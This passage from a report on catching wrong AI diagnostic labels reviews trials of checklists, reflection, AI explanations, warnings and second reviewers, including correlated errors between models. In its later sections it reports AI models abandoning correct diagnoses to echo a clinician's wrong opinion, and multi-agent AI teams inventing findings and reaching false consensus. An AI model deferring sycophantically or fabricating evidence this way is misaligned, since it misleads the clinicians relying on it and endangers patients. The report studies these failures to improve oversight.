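Mamede and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such courses had made physicians more aware of biases but had largely failed to change their performance. Where researchers measured diagnostic errors, the rates stayed the same. Norman still saw little evidence of a benefit in August 2026. He points out that Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired much of this teaching, also wrote that "little can be achieved without a considerable investment of effort".

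In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, Ginsburg (2025) takes a more favourable view, describing the research as mixed but tending to show a benefit "over a variety of outcome measures". The two views may differ little, because a course can improve a doctor's score on a test about biases without improving his diagnoses, which are all that matter for late review.

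Training in AI use has not been enough either. The physicians in the Lahore trial had just spent 20 hours learning to use LLMs and evaluate their output, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

Teaching the findings that distinguish similar diseases has better support. In Mamede and colleagues' experiment, residents spent two hours on such findings. A week later, those who had the relevant training gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.30 times in three cases, compared with 0.60 for those who did not.

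### Structured reflection

Structured reflection, also called deliberate or guided reflection, is a written procedure for reconsidering a diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* and later trials describe much the same steps:

1. Read the case and write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that should be present but are not.
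3. Name some alternative diagnoses and make the same lists for each.
4. Rank all the diagnoses and choose a final one.

The last part of step 2 could help with the woman's case. The senior physician might write under "pulmonary embolism" that he would expect a swollen calf in some patients, then find that the chart doesn't mention her legs. This would help only if he recognised that nobody had checked them, and did not count the swelling as absent.

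The best-known test of prompts to reflect is a 2010 experiment by Mamede and her colleagues. As *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes it, 36 residents evaluated six cases and then diagnosed eight others as fast as they could. Four of the eight resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses, and the second-year residents tended to give the wrong, familiar answer. When the residents then worked through four cases using a reflection procedure, they were right significantly more often. However, the experiment compared reflection with deliberately hurried diagnosis, so it shows less about reviewers who already take reasonable care.

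Reviews of the research have nonetheless favoured reflection. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that two strategies consistently helped: reflection and cognitive forcing, in which a rule or prompt makes the doctor stop and consider something specific.

Two of the same researchers then got a much less encouraging result. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four cases each. One group wrote down only a first impression. The others used the reflection procedure and had to name either two or six alternatives, although those asked for six named only three on average.

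| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on their list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The students who reflected listed the correct disease in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 42%. They changed their first diagnosis 70 times, correcting a mistake 30 times and replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 40 times. This is consistent with the knowledge account, because these students could think of the right disease but apparently could not tell that it fitted best.

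Experienced doctors may benefit more than students. Lambe and colleagues suggest that the procedure adds little for students because they already reason slowly. They also suggest that reflection may help mainly with complex cases, and the cases in their study were not complex. But the procedure takes time, and the students had up to 15 minutes per case.

Reflection does not seem to make a doctor's confidence a better guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that students diagnosing skin lesions became more accurate when they reflected, but their confidence hardly changed and matched their accuracy no better than before. A hospital therefore could not rely on reviewers' doubts after reflection to decide which cases to refer.

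### Checklists and time-outs

A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause before the doctor commits to a diagnosis. A checklist gives the doctor specific things to do during that pause. Some checklists contain questions about the doctor's thinking, such as "is this a patient I don't like?" Others list tasks, such as calculating the heart rate from an ECG and measuring each interval.

In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues found 14 studies that measured the effect of a checklist on diagnosis. Seven reported an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. The weaker studies reported improvements more often, in four of five before-and-after comparisons but only two of six randomised trials. Most of the studies took place outside clinics.

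Task checklists reduced errors in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for checklists aimed at the doctor's thinking, and one of those four had the mixed result. This is only weak evidence that task checklists work better, because some checklists did both and count in each group, and the five successes came from only three different checklists. In one of the two successful randomised trials, doctors using an ECG checklist corrected 27% of their errors, compared with 4% without it. In the other, a checklist for reading X-rays with several abnormalities raised the share of abnormalities doctors found from 41.9% to 50.1%.

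O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist of the other kind. Its name, SLOW, was itself a reminder, and its letters stood for four prompts, which were to ask whether one was sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite, and think of the worst case. The online trial used ten cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, doctors in the SLOW group had to complete the prompts before moving on.

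Doctors given the SLOW prompts got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for doctors without them. Any difference in the time the two groups took was within the limits of chance. In the case designed to produce diagnostic momentum, four of 37 doctors were right with the prompts and three of 37 without.

About three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76. Even so, the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about half a case out of ten, which is less than the researchers had hoped for. In separate interviews, doctors liked the tool and said it made them more thoughtful, so a hospital that judged a checklist by its users' opinions could easily adopt one that has no effect.

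Cognitive reasoning tools improve diagnostic accuracy only slightly on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled controlled experiments on tools meant for use at work. Excluding three experiments that first trained people with the tool, it estimated a benefit of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one. It did not identify any feature that made some tools work better than others.

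There is less evidence about time-outs. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results among students and residents, and *Diagnostic Reboot* notes a lack of real-world data on slowing down, especially for hospital inpatients.

A checklist is likely to help the senior physician more if it gives him a task than if it asks about his thinking. He can tick "yes" to having considered alternatives without re-examining the patient. If the checklist requires an examination of both legs for every breathless patient, someone has to go back to the bedside, where the missing finding is. Nobody has tested that checklist on cases where the AI's label is wrong.

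### Explanations from the AI

An explanation is meant to let reviewers check the AI's reasoning and reject conclusions based on bad reasons. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested this with hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. They saw an AI's rating for each condition, and half of them also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the ratings.

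University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the 457 participants were right about 73% of the time without AI, and that a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with the heat map. The researchers also trained some models to be systematically wrong, for example by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to the 61.7% that AuntMinnieEurope reported.

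The heat maps did not stop the biased models from misleading clinicians, even when the maps highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician had to understand what the map represented, notice that the marked area had nothing to do with pneumonia, and discount the rating. When the AI was accurate, the explanation raised clinicians' accuracy by about 1.5 points, far less than a biased model lowered it.

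LLMs can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
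|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning did copy wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw the ranked list. But those who saw hardly any explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the full reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

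GPT-4 also scored slightly better when prompted for step-by-step reasoning, so the radiologists who saw those answers had better advice to follow. Their advantage persisted after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. An accuracy of 80% on 20 cases means that the last row's figure for wrong diagnoses comes from just four cases. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without seeing GPT-4's answer.

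The poor result for the ranked list suggests that showing alternatives does not always help. The long lists that helped family physicians in the trials by Kostopoulou and her colleagues were in random order and gave no arguments. GPT-4's list showed radiologists which diagnosis was most likely and why, so it probably acted more like a single diagnosis than a reminder to consider others.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians mostly gave up a right answer when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong one. The senior physician might read, correctly, that the woman has known heart failure, low oxygen and a high BNP. This would make the label look better supported, but the physician would not learn from it that nobody had examined her legs.

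### Judging the AI's list before using it

Reviewers can be asked to judge the AI's reliability instead of being given an explanation. The aim is trust calibration, or matching one's trust in a tool to how often it is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tried this with 20 physicians in Japan in 2023, in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. Each physician had three minutes per case to read a patient's history and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, then name up to three of their own. The list contained the correct diagnosis in half of the 20 cases. For each case, ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

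Those physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the ten who did not have to judge the list. The difference was not significant. The trial found no sign of a benefit, though it had too few participants to rule out a modest one.

Their judgements of the list were right 61.5% of the time, and the errors were very one-sided:

| | Judged that the list contained the diagnosis | Judged that it did not |
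|---|---|---|
| List contained it (100 judgements) | 87 | 13 |
| List did not contain it (100 judgements) | 64 | 36 |

The physicians approved the list three times out of four, although it was right only half the time. They recognised 36% of the bad lists, which are the ones late review needs to catch. Asking the question may have increased their trust in the AI, since they put its accuracy at 72.5% afterwards, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

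When the physicians judged the list correctly, they diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a reason to improve the calibration method, but good judgement of the list may be a result of good diagnosis rather than a cause, because a physician who knows what is wrong with the patient can easily tell whether the list includes it. In their next trial, they plan to tell physicians the AI's accuracy in advance and have a second system alert them when they trust the AI too much or too little. They estimate the trial would need about 158 participants.

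### Warnings matched to the case

Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Lahore trial, have designed a trial of a similar idea. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes two nudges, or small changes in how the software presents its advice. Physicians in the treatment group first see how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets. They then see a coloured signal beside each recommendation, with red for low confidence. The control group sees the recommendations without either nudge.

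Even if physicians do better with the nudges, this design can't show which one helped, because everyone in the treatment group sees both. The coloured signals might account for the whole gain. The accuracy figure might make physicians more careful, or it might make them trust ChatGPT more and cancel part of the signals' benefit. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with one seeing both nudges, one only the figure, one only the signals, and one neither. A score on standard tests may also be a poor measure of how reliably the tool tells a clot from heart failure.

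The signal can be wrong too. Take the earlier group of 1,000 breathless patients, in which the AI gave 905 the label "heart failure exacerbation" and 50 of those had a clot. Suppose the light is green for 90% of the correct labels and red for 80% of the wrong ones:

| | Patients with the label | Patients with a clot | Chance of a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 905 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Green | 780 | 10 | 1.3% |
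| Red | 125 | 40 | 32% |

This light is informative, but whether it helps depends on what the doctor would have done without it. A doctor who would have approved every label now has a strong reason to scan 125 patients and can find 40 clots. A doctor who scans whenever the chance of a clot is above 2% would have scanned all 905 patients and found all 50 clots. With the light, he skips the 780 patients who get a green result, which spares them a scan but misses ten clots.

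Suppose the light relies on other AI models that are misled by the same details as the first, and it turns red for only 40% of the wrong labels. Thirty patients with clots get a green light, and the chance of a clot among all patients with a green light is 3.8%. Under his own rule, the second doctor should scan them. If he believes the light is as good as the one in the table, he will think the chance is 1.3% and send them to the ward. A false green light is worse for a patient than no light because it removes a doubt the doctor would otherwise have had.

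In the table, 85 of the 125 red lights are false alarms on correct labels. After a few weeks of scans that find nothing, a doctor might reasonably start to ignore the lights.

Some tools not only warn about doubtful answers but withhold them. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* found that letting an AI read chest X-rays first and leave the uncertain ones to physicians would have been more accurate than either working alone. Such calculations combine separate readings by the AI and the physicians, so they assume that physicians who know the AI gave no answer will judge the case as they would without AI.

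Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of breathing failure. Each clinician treated some patients without AI. One group then saw all the AI's ratings for more patients. For the other group, the software replaced every wrong rating, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

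| Decisions where the AI's rating was wrong or withheld | No AI | Rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong ratings stopped the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which ratings to withhold, so no real tool could choose them as well. Although participants had to confirm that a withheld rating gave no indication of whether the condition was present, some may still have taken it to mean the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions the AI had rated. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those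 who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

The experiment did not include pulmonary embolism, but if the woman's screen showed a high rating for heart failure and "the model defers to you" for a clot, the doctor might treat the heart failure and not consider the clot further. An instruction to examine her legs would be harder to mistake for reassurance.

### Effort, durability and noticing the problem

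| Remedy | Effort for the reviewer | Longest benefit in these tests | Who has to notice that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on biases | A course, perhaps repeated | No clear fall in errors | The reviewer |
| Training on similar diseases | Two hours for each group of diseases | One week | The reviewer, from the findings |
| Structured reflection | Several minutes per case | The case at hand | Nobody at first, if every case requires it |
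| Task checklist | A few set steps per case | The case at hand | Nobody at first, if every case requires it |
| AI explanation | Reading it | The case at hand | The reviewer |
| Judging the AI's list | One question per case | None found | The reviewer |
| Warning | A glance, then a closer look | Not established | The software |

Remedies that depend on the reviewer noticing a problem have mostly worked poorly, as one would expect if reviewers are confident in the wrong diagnosis and so have no reason to look for a problem. Compulsory reflection and task checklists avoid this difficulty, but they take time. If reflection took five minutes per case, a physician approving 30 plans in a morning would need two and a half hours for it. In practice, the physician would probably fill in the form with whatever supported the plan.

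A hospital could use warnings to choose the cases and a task checklist to specify what to do about them. The light in the first example would mark about one label in seven red, or roughly four of the 30 plans. The physician would have time to send someone back to those four patients. This approach would still miss clots in cases with a green light, so the hospital would have to examine some of those cases at random to estimate how many clots it was missing.

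None of these experiments shows that a remedy keeps working through months of routine use. Doctors may come to ignore a coloured light or tick a checklist without reading it. Knowledge of how to tell two diseases apart might last longer if they use it every week.

### Testing the remedies in routine care

A hospital network could test a warning and a task checklist in one trial by randomly assigning reviewing doctors to receive the warning, the checklist, both or neither. It should randomize doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who has learned to check one breathless patient's legs is likely to check the next one's too.

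The main outcome would be the share of wrong AI labels that reviewers corrected before the patient came to harm. Researchers would also have to count the correct labels that reviewers rejected, the extra scans they ordered and the minutes they spent, because reviewers could catch every error by distrusting every label. To find errors that everyone missed, researchers could use the random D-dimer tests and follow-up scans outlined earlier, applied equally in all four groups.

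Suppose reviewers currently correct 40% of wrong labels and a remedy would raise this to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would take about 170 wrong labels with the remedy and 170 without it. If the tool is wrong for 5% of patients, that is 3,400 patients on each side. Patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, which makes each of them less informative. With ten wrong labels per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by 45%:

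3,400 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 4,930

A trial of about 9,900 patients could test both the warning and the checklist, provided neither changes the effect of the other. Half of the doctors would get the warning, and half of each group would get the checklist. Testing whether the two work better together would take far more patients.

The trial should run for at least six months and compare the first month with the last. It should also record whether doctors carried out each step on the checklist. If they stopped examining patients' legs but kept ticking the box, the problem would be compliance, which a better-worded checklist would be unlikely to solve.

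## Whether a later check is independent of the first

A hospital that doesn't trust one reviewer to catch wrong labels can add another. A second physician could read the woman's chart after the senior physician has approved it, or a second AI could check the first one's diagnosis. If each reviewer gets one case in ten wrong and their misses are unrelated, only about one case in a hundred will get past both. But the misses are usually related, for several reasons.

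### The chance that both miss

Let m1 and m2 be the shares of cases that the first and second reviewers get wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The chance that both reviewers miss the same case is:

m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

If both miss 10% of cases, the first part is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09:

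| Correlation | Calculation | Both miss | Of 100 cases the first reviewer misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.045 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 0 |

The formula is the same for two doctors, two AI models or one of each. In every row the second reviewer is right about 90% of patients, so you can't tell from overall accuracy how many of the first reviewer's errors the second will catch.

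A less accurate second reviewer can be the better choice if their misses are independent of the first reviewer's. When the first reviewer misses 10% of cases, a second who misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses, leaves 3.8% of cases wrong, while one who misses 20% independently leaves 2%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, so a checker that flagged every diagnosis would look perfect. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) warns that a model can do well on standard measures by labelling most notes the same way. The study tested 15 LLMs on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without, because a useful checker has to tell them apart.

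### Why reviewers fail together

Some cases are harder than others, and this alone makes misses coincide. Suppose two doctors work in separate rooms and never confer. One case in ten is hard, and each doctor gets 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones wrong. Each is then wrong 10% of the time, but the chance that both are wrong is:

(0.9 × 0.05²) + (0.1 × 0.55²) ≈ 3.3%

That is more than three times the 1% expected from independent reviewers, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 software experiment with the same result. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and over a million tests of each, the versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

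Reviewers of the woman's case share more than a difficult patient:

| What they share | In the woman's case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody has examined her legs | A new examination |
| Sight of the first answer | Each reviewer reads "heart failure exacerbation" before judging | Hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded a diagnosis |
| Training | Two AI models learned from much the same medical text | A different kind of reviewer |
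| Deference to authority | A junior doctor or an AI gives way to the senior physician | Hiding who made the first diagnosis |

Removing one source of dependence between the two checks leaves the others in place. A second physician who has never seen the label can still miss the clot if nobody has examined the patient's legs.

### When the second reader knows the first answer

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial of how seeing an earlier diagnosis affects specialists' own. The 149 participants, who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, each read the same 18 biopsies twice, at least a year apart. In the second reading, they also saw another specialist's real diagnosis for some of the biopsies, chosen at random. That diagnosis was either more or less severe than their own first reading.

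Participants were 1.52 times as likely to make their diagnosis more severe after seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis as after seeing none, and 1.38 times as likely to make it less severe after seeing a less severe one. The comparison with seeing no earlier diagnosis accounts for ordinary changes of mind, which Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study could not rule out. The earlier diagnoses also led some participants away from correct answers. Specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all showed a similar pattern, so a hospital can't rely on reviewers' own reports that they are independent.

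The effect looks smaller in routine breast screening. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.12 million women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. If the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time when they could see the decision and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

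Readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader learns very little from seeing another all-clear. This limits how reassuring it is that a visible all-clear had no effect. "Heart failure exacerbation" is more like a recall decision because it gives the reviewer something specific to look for. Hiding the first decision made no clear difference to how many cancers the English centres found, but the centres weren't randomly assigned to hide decisions, and some of the differences between them existed before the second reader looked at anything. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch programme in which readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when they could. That programme didn't use arbitration to settle disagreements, so independence may have mattered more there.

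An independent second reader catches errors. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, a second reader who couldn't see the first decision found 82 cancers beyond the 616 found by single reading. Finding them meant recalling another 612 women.

Even people who never confer make some of the same errors, as the calculation with easy and hard cases predicts. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote of their separate answers was right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. AI help during the task made the remaining errors more varied, so people who use the same tool don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

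### Models that make the same mistakes

A second AI model may repeat the first one's errors even if a different company built it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and people would pick those more often too.

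The 60% figure describes which answers two models give when both are wrong, while the correlation in the formula concerns how often both are wrong. A hospital needs to know both, because disagreement between two wrong models is a warning to the doctor, while a shared mistake looks like confirmation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the two.

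Studies outside medicine also find a lot of overlap between models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested legal knowledge and found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That 0.77 shouldn't go into the formula, because it is based on the size of errors in predicted probabilities. An event that nobody could have foreseen also produces large errors in every forecast at once.

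The closest medical evidence comes from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compared AI systems and physicians on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five AI systems gave the wrong first diagnosis. The published counts imply that the systems missed at most about 35% of cases on average. If their misses had been independent, we would expect all five to miss the same case fewer than one time in the 150 cases. In seven of the eight cases, every physician who answered was wrong too. In a few of these cases, the reference diagnosis may have been wrong or the evidence may have been insufficient to support it.

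Doctors and AI models still catch a useful share of each other's errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) found that when an LLM's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time. According to Amoei and colleagues, the same study found that a model's errors differed more from a physician's than from another model's. This favours pairing an AI with a doctor over pairing it with another AI. However, Amoei and colleagues also cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

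Several models can still do better than one. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), the correct diagnosis was among the top five 59.0% of the time for single models and 75.3% for three models combined. With independent misses, at least one of the three would have listed it about 93% of the time:

1 − 0.41³ ≈ 0.93

Asking the same model again is a much weaker check. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took eight answers from a small model to each question in several medical tests. In one set, all eight agreed at once on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. On expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A check that flags only disagreement would have missed all of these errors.

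### A correct diagnosis abandoned on a doctor's word

An AI checker can reach its own diagnosis and then give it up. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ROUNDS*, using the 1,035 cases from their earlier MINT benchmark. Seven models received all the findings in sequence and then gave a diagnosis without seeing answer options. The researchers then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. The models could keep their answer, change it or abstain.

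Every model was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points less accurate after a wrong diagnosis from clinicians than after the same wrong diagnosis from neighbours. GPT-5-mini dropped 159 correct diagnoses when the wrong diagnosis came from clinicians and 20 when it came from neighbours. In 116 of those 159 cases it switched to a wrong diagnosis, nearly always the suggested one, and in the other 43 it abstained.

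The two prompts also differed in other wording, so the researchers ran a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians as the source and 71.8% with neighbours. For this model, the source seems to explain only about half of the 14-point gap in the main test.

This failure differs from premature closure. The models in ROUNDS had every finding in the case and often had the right answer, but dropped it. In MINT, commercial models had often used later findings to correct themselves. The same readiness to revise did harm in ROUNDS because the only new information was someone's opinion.

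Some deference to clinicians is reasonable, since they are right more often than neighbours, and the advice in this test was always wrong. But deference defeats the purpose of a second opinion. Suppose a second AI correctly suggests that the woman has a clot, then withdraws it on learning that the senior physician has diagnosed heart failure. The chart now shows two opinions that agree, but the second only repeats the physician's. The same thing happened when AI models copied diagnoses from the doctors who consulted them.

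The number of clinicians supporting each diagnosis also influenced the models. In another control, GPT-5-mini was right in 82.9% of cases when the prompt named both the correct and the wrong diagnosis without votes. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when the prompt added that one of five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis, and rose to 90.0% when four did. But a vote count doesn't show whether the clinicians each examined the patient or all read the same triage label.

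The results may not carry over to the strongest current models. Most of the seven models tested were small or built for medicine, and the four medical models were swayed more than the three general ones on the exam cases. In Lopez and colleagues' test, GPT-5 versions with reasoning turned on rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis under pressure. An LLM scored the ROUNDS answers, and when two resident physicians checked a sample of the matches it had accepted, they confirmed only 69%. This makes the absolute accuracy figures less reliable than the comparison between clinicians and neighbours.

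### How AI teams reach a false consensus

Some medical AI systems simulate a team meeting in which several agents discuss the case as specialists and another writes the conclusion. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, ran six such designs on 14,400 test cases. A separate AI auditor checked each discussion at set points for ten kinds of failure.

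Most misreadings occurred at the first step. In 16.6% of cases, an agent stated a finding that the text or image did not support, and later agents often built on it without rechecking the source. In one case, an agent mistook the label on a pathology specimen for a surgical clamp. Its first answer was still correct, but the agents elaborated on the imagined surgery during discussion until they all agreed on a wrong answer.

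In 98.4% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of rechecking the evidence. A single repetition was enough to count, and repeating a correct view does no harm, so this figure overstates the problem. It is more worrying that, in 35% of first-round summaries, the summarising agent relied on another agent's role, such as "radiologist", when it should have checked the evidence. By the third round, this had risen to 69%, and failures to deal with contradictions had risen from 3% to 70%. Cases that go to a third round are probably more contested to begin with, so the extra rounds may not have caused all of the increase.

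The team overrode a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases, which is the most direct sign of harm. Some of these rates are probably too high, because medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 auditor-flagged failures they reviewed. The audit used benchmark questions, with no real patients or clinicians, so it doesn't measure how often a doctor would have accepted the team's answer.

Even when all the agents agreed, their reasons were sometimes incompatible. In one case, three agents chose the same answer about a cancer but applied conflicting staging rules, and the summarising agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) similarly warns that two clinical models can reach the same answer through largely different reasoning. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion unless the later agent has gone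 back to the source material and added something.

### Checks that go back to the evidence

UCAgents (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system for medical images, makes its agents return to the image and stops them from changing sides. Two copies of a model first read the image separately. If they agree, a third agent compares their claims with the image and gives its own answer. If the two copies disagree, or the third agent reaches a different answer, two critics each look for faults in one of the diagnoses. A leader asks each critic one question and then decides.

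With GPT-4 as the underlying model, UCAgents answered 71.3% of questions about pathology images correctly, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4 alone and 65.3% for an earlier system with open debate. In a separate test on radiology images with a smaller model, removing the third agent's review lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 57.5%.

However, when both copies and the third agent agreed on a pathology image, they were right only 73.5% of the time. All the agents use the same underlying model, so they share the same training, and the third agent reads the others' reports before giving its answer. Feng, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't supply medical knowledge the model doesn't have.

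For *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) used 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents to build a profile of what each diagnosis requires. Each profile lists findings for and against the disease, similar conditions to rule out, essential tests, and what must be true before closing the case. When a model proposes a diagnosis, VeriDx marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated, and can add a missing test or delay the final answer. It treats a finding nobody has looked for as missing, not normal. A similar profile for heart failure could list a clot as a condition to rule out and the examination of the woman's legs as unresolved.

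Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 complex lung cases that unfolded in three stages. Removing parts of the system lowered GPT-5.5's scores (out of 1):

| Version | Revising the diagnosis | Planning tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriDx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Without the check before closing | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The profiles improved the investigation much more than the final diagnosis. For the woman, a better investigation might be enough, because a plan that included her legs would give the doctor a finding to act on. But the profiles prompt the model to request essential tests, and the planning score rewards requesting them, so some of the gain was built in. VeriDx also uses LLMs to extract the model's claims and judge whether it has met the requirements, so its checks could miss an early misreading too. Cao and Chen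 didn't test it with clinicians, outside respiratory medicine, or on a case that someone else had already mislabeled.

Wang and colleagues test a unanimous answer by searching for evidence against it. The model writes search queries that could support a different answer, retrieves documents, and answers the question eight more times with access to those documents. Depending on the test, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

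A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but most wrong answers don't change. Suppose that 20% of the 100 wrong answers in the first set change, along with 4% of the 646 correct ones. A reviewer would get about 46 alerts, 20 of them for real errors, and no alert for the other 80 errors.

### Measuring shared misses on real cases

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published how often its unaided clinicians and a fixed version of an LLM are wrong on the same cases. They recommend measuring this before adopting a tool, and give an invented example of 1,000 cases:

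| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

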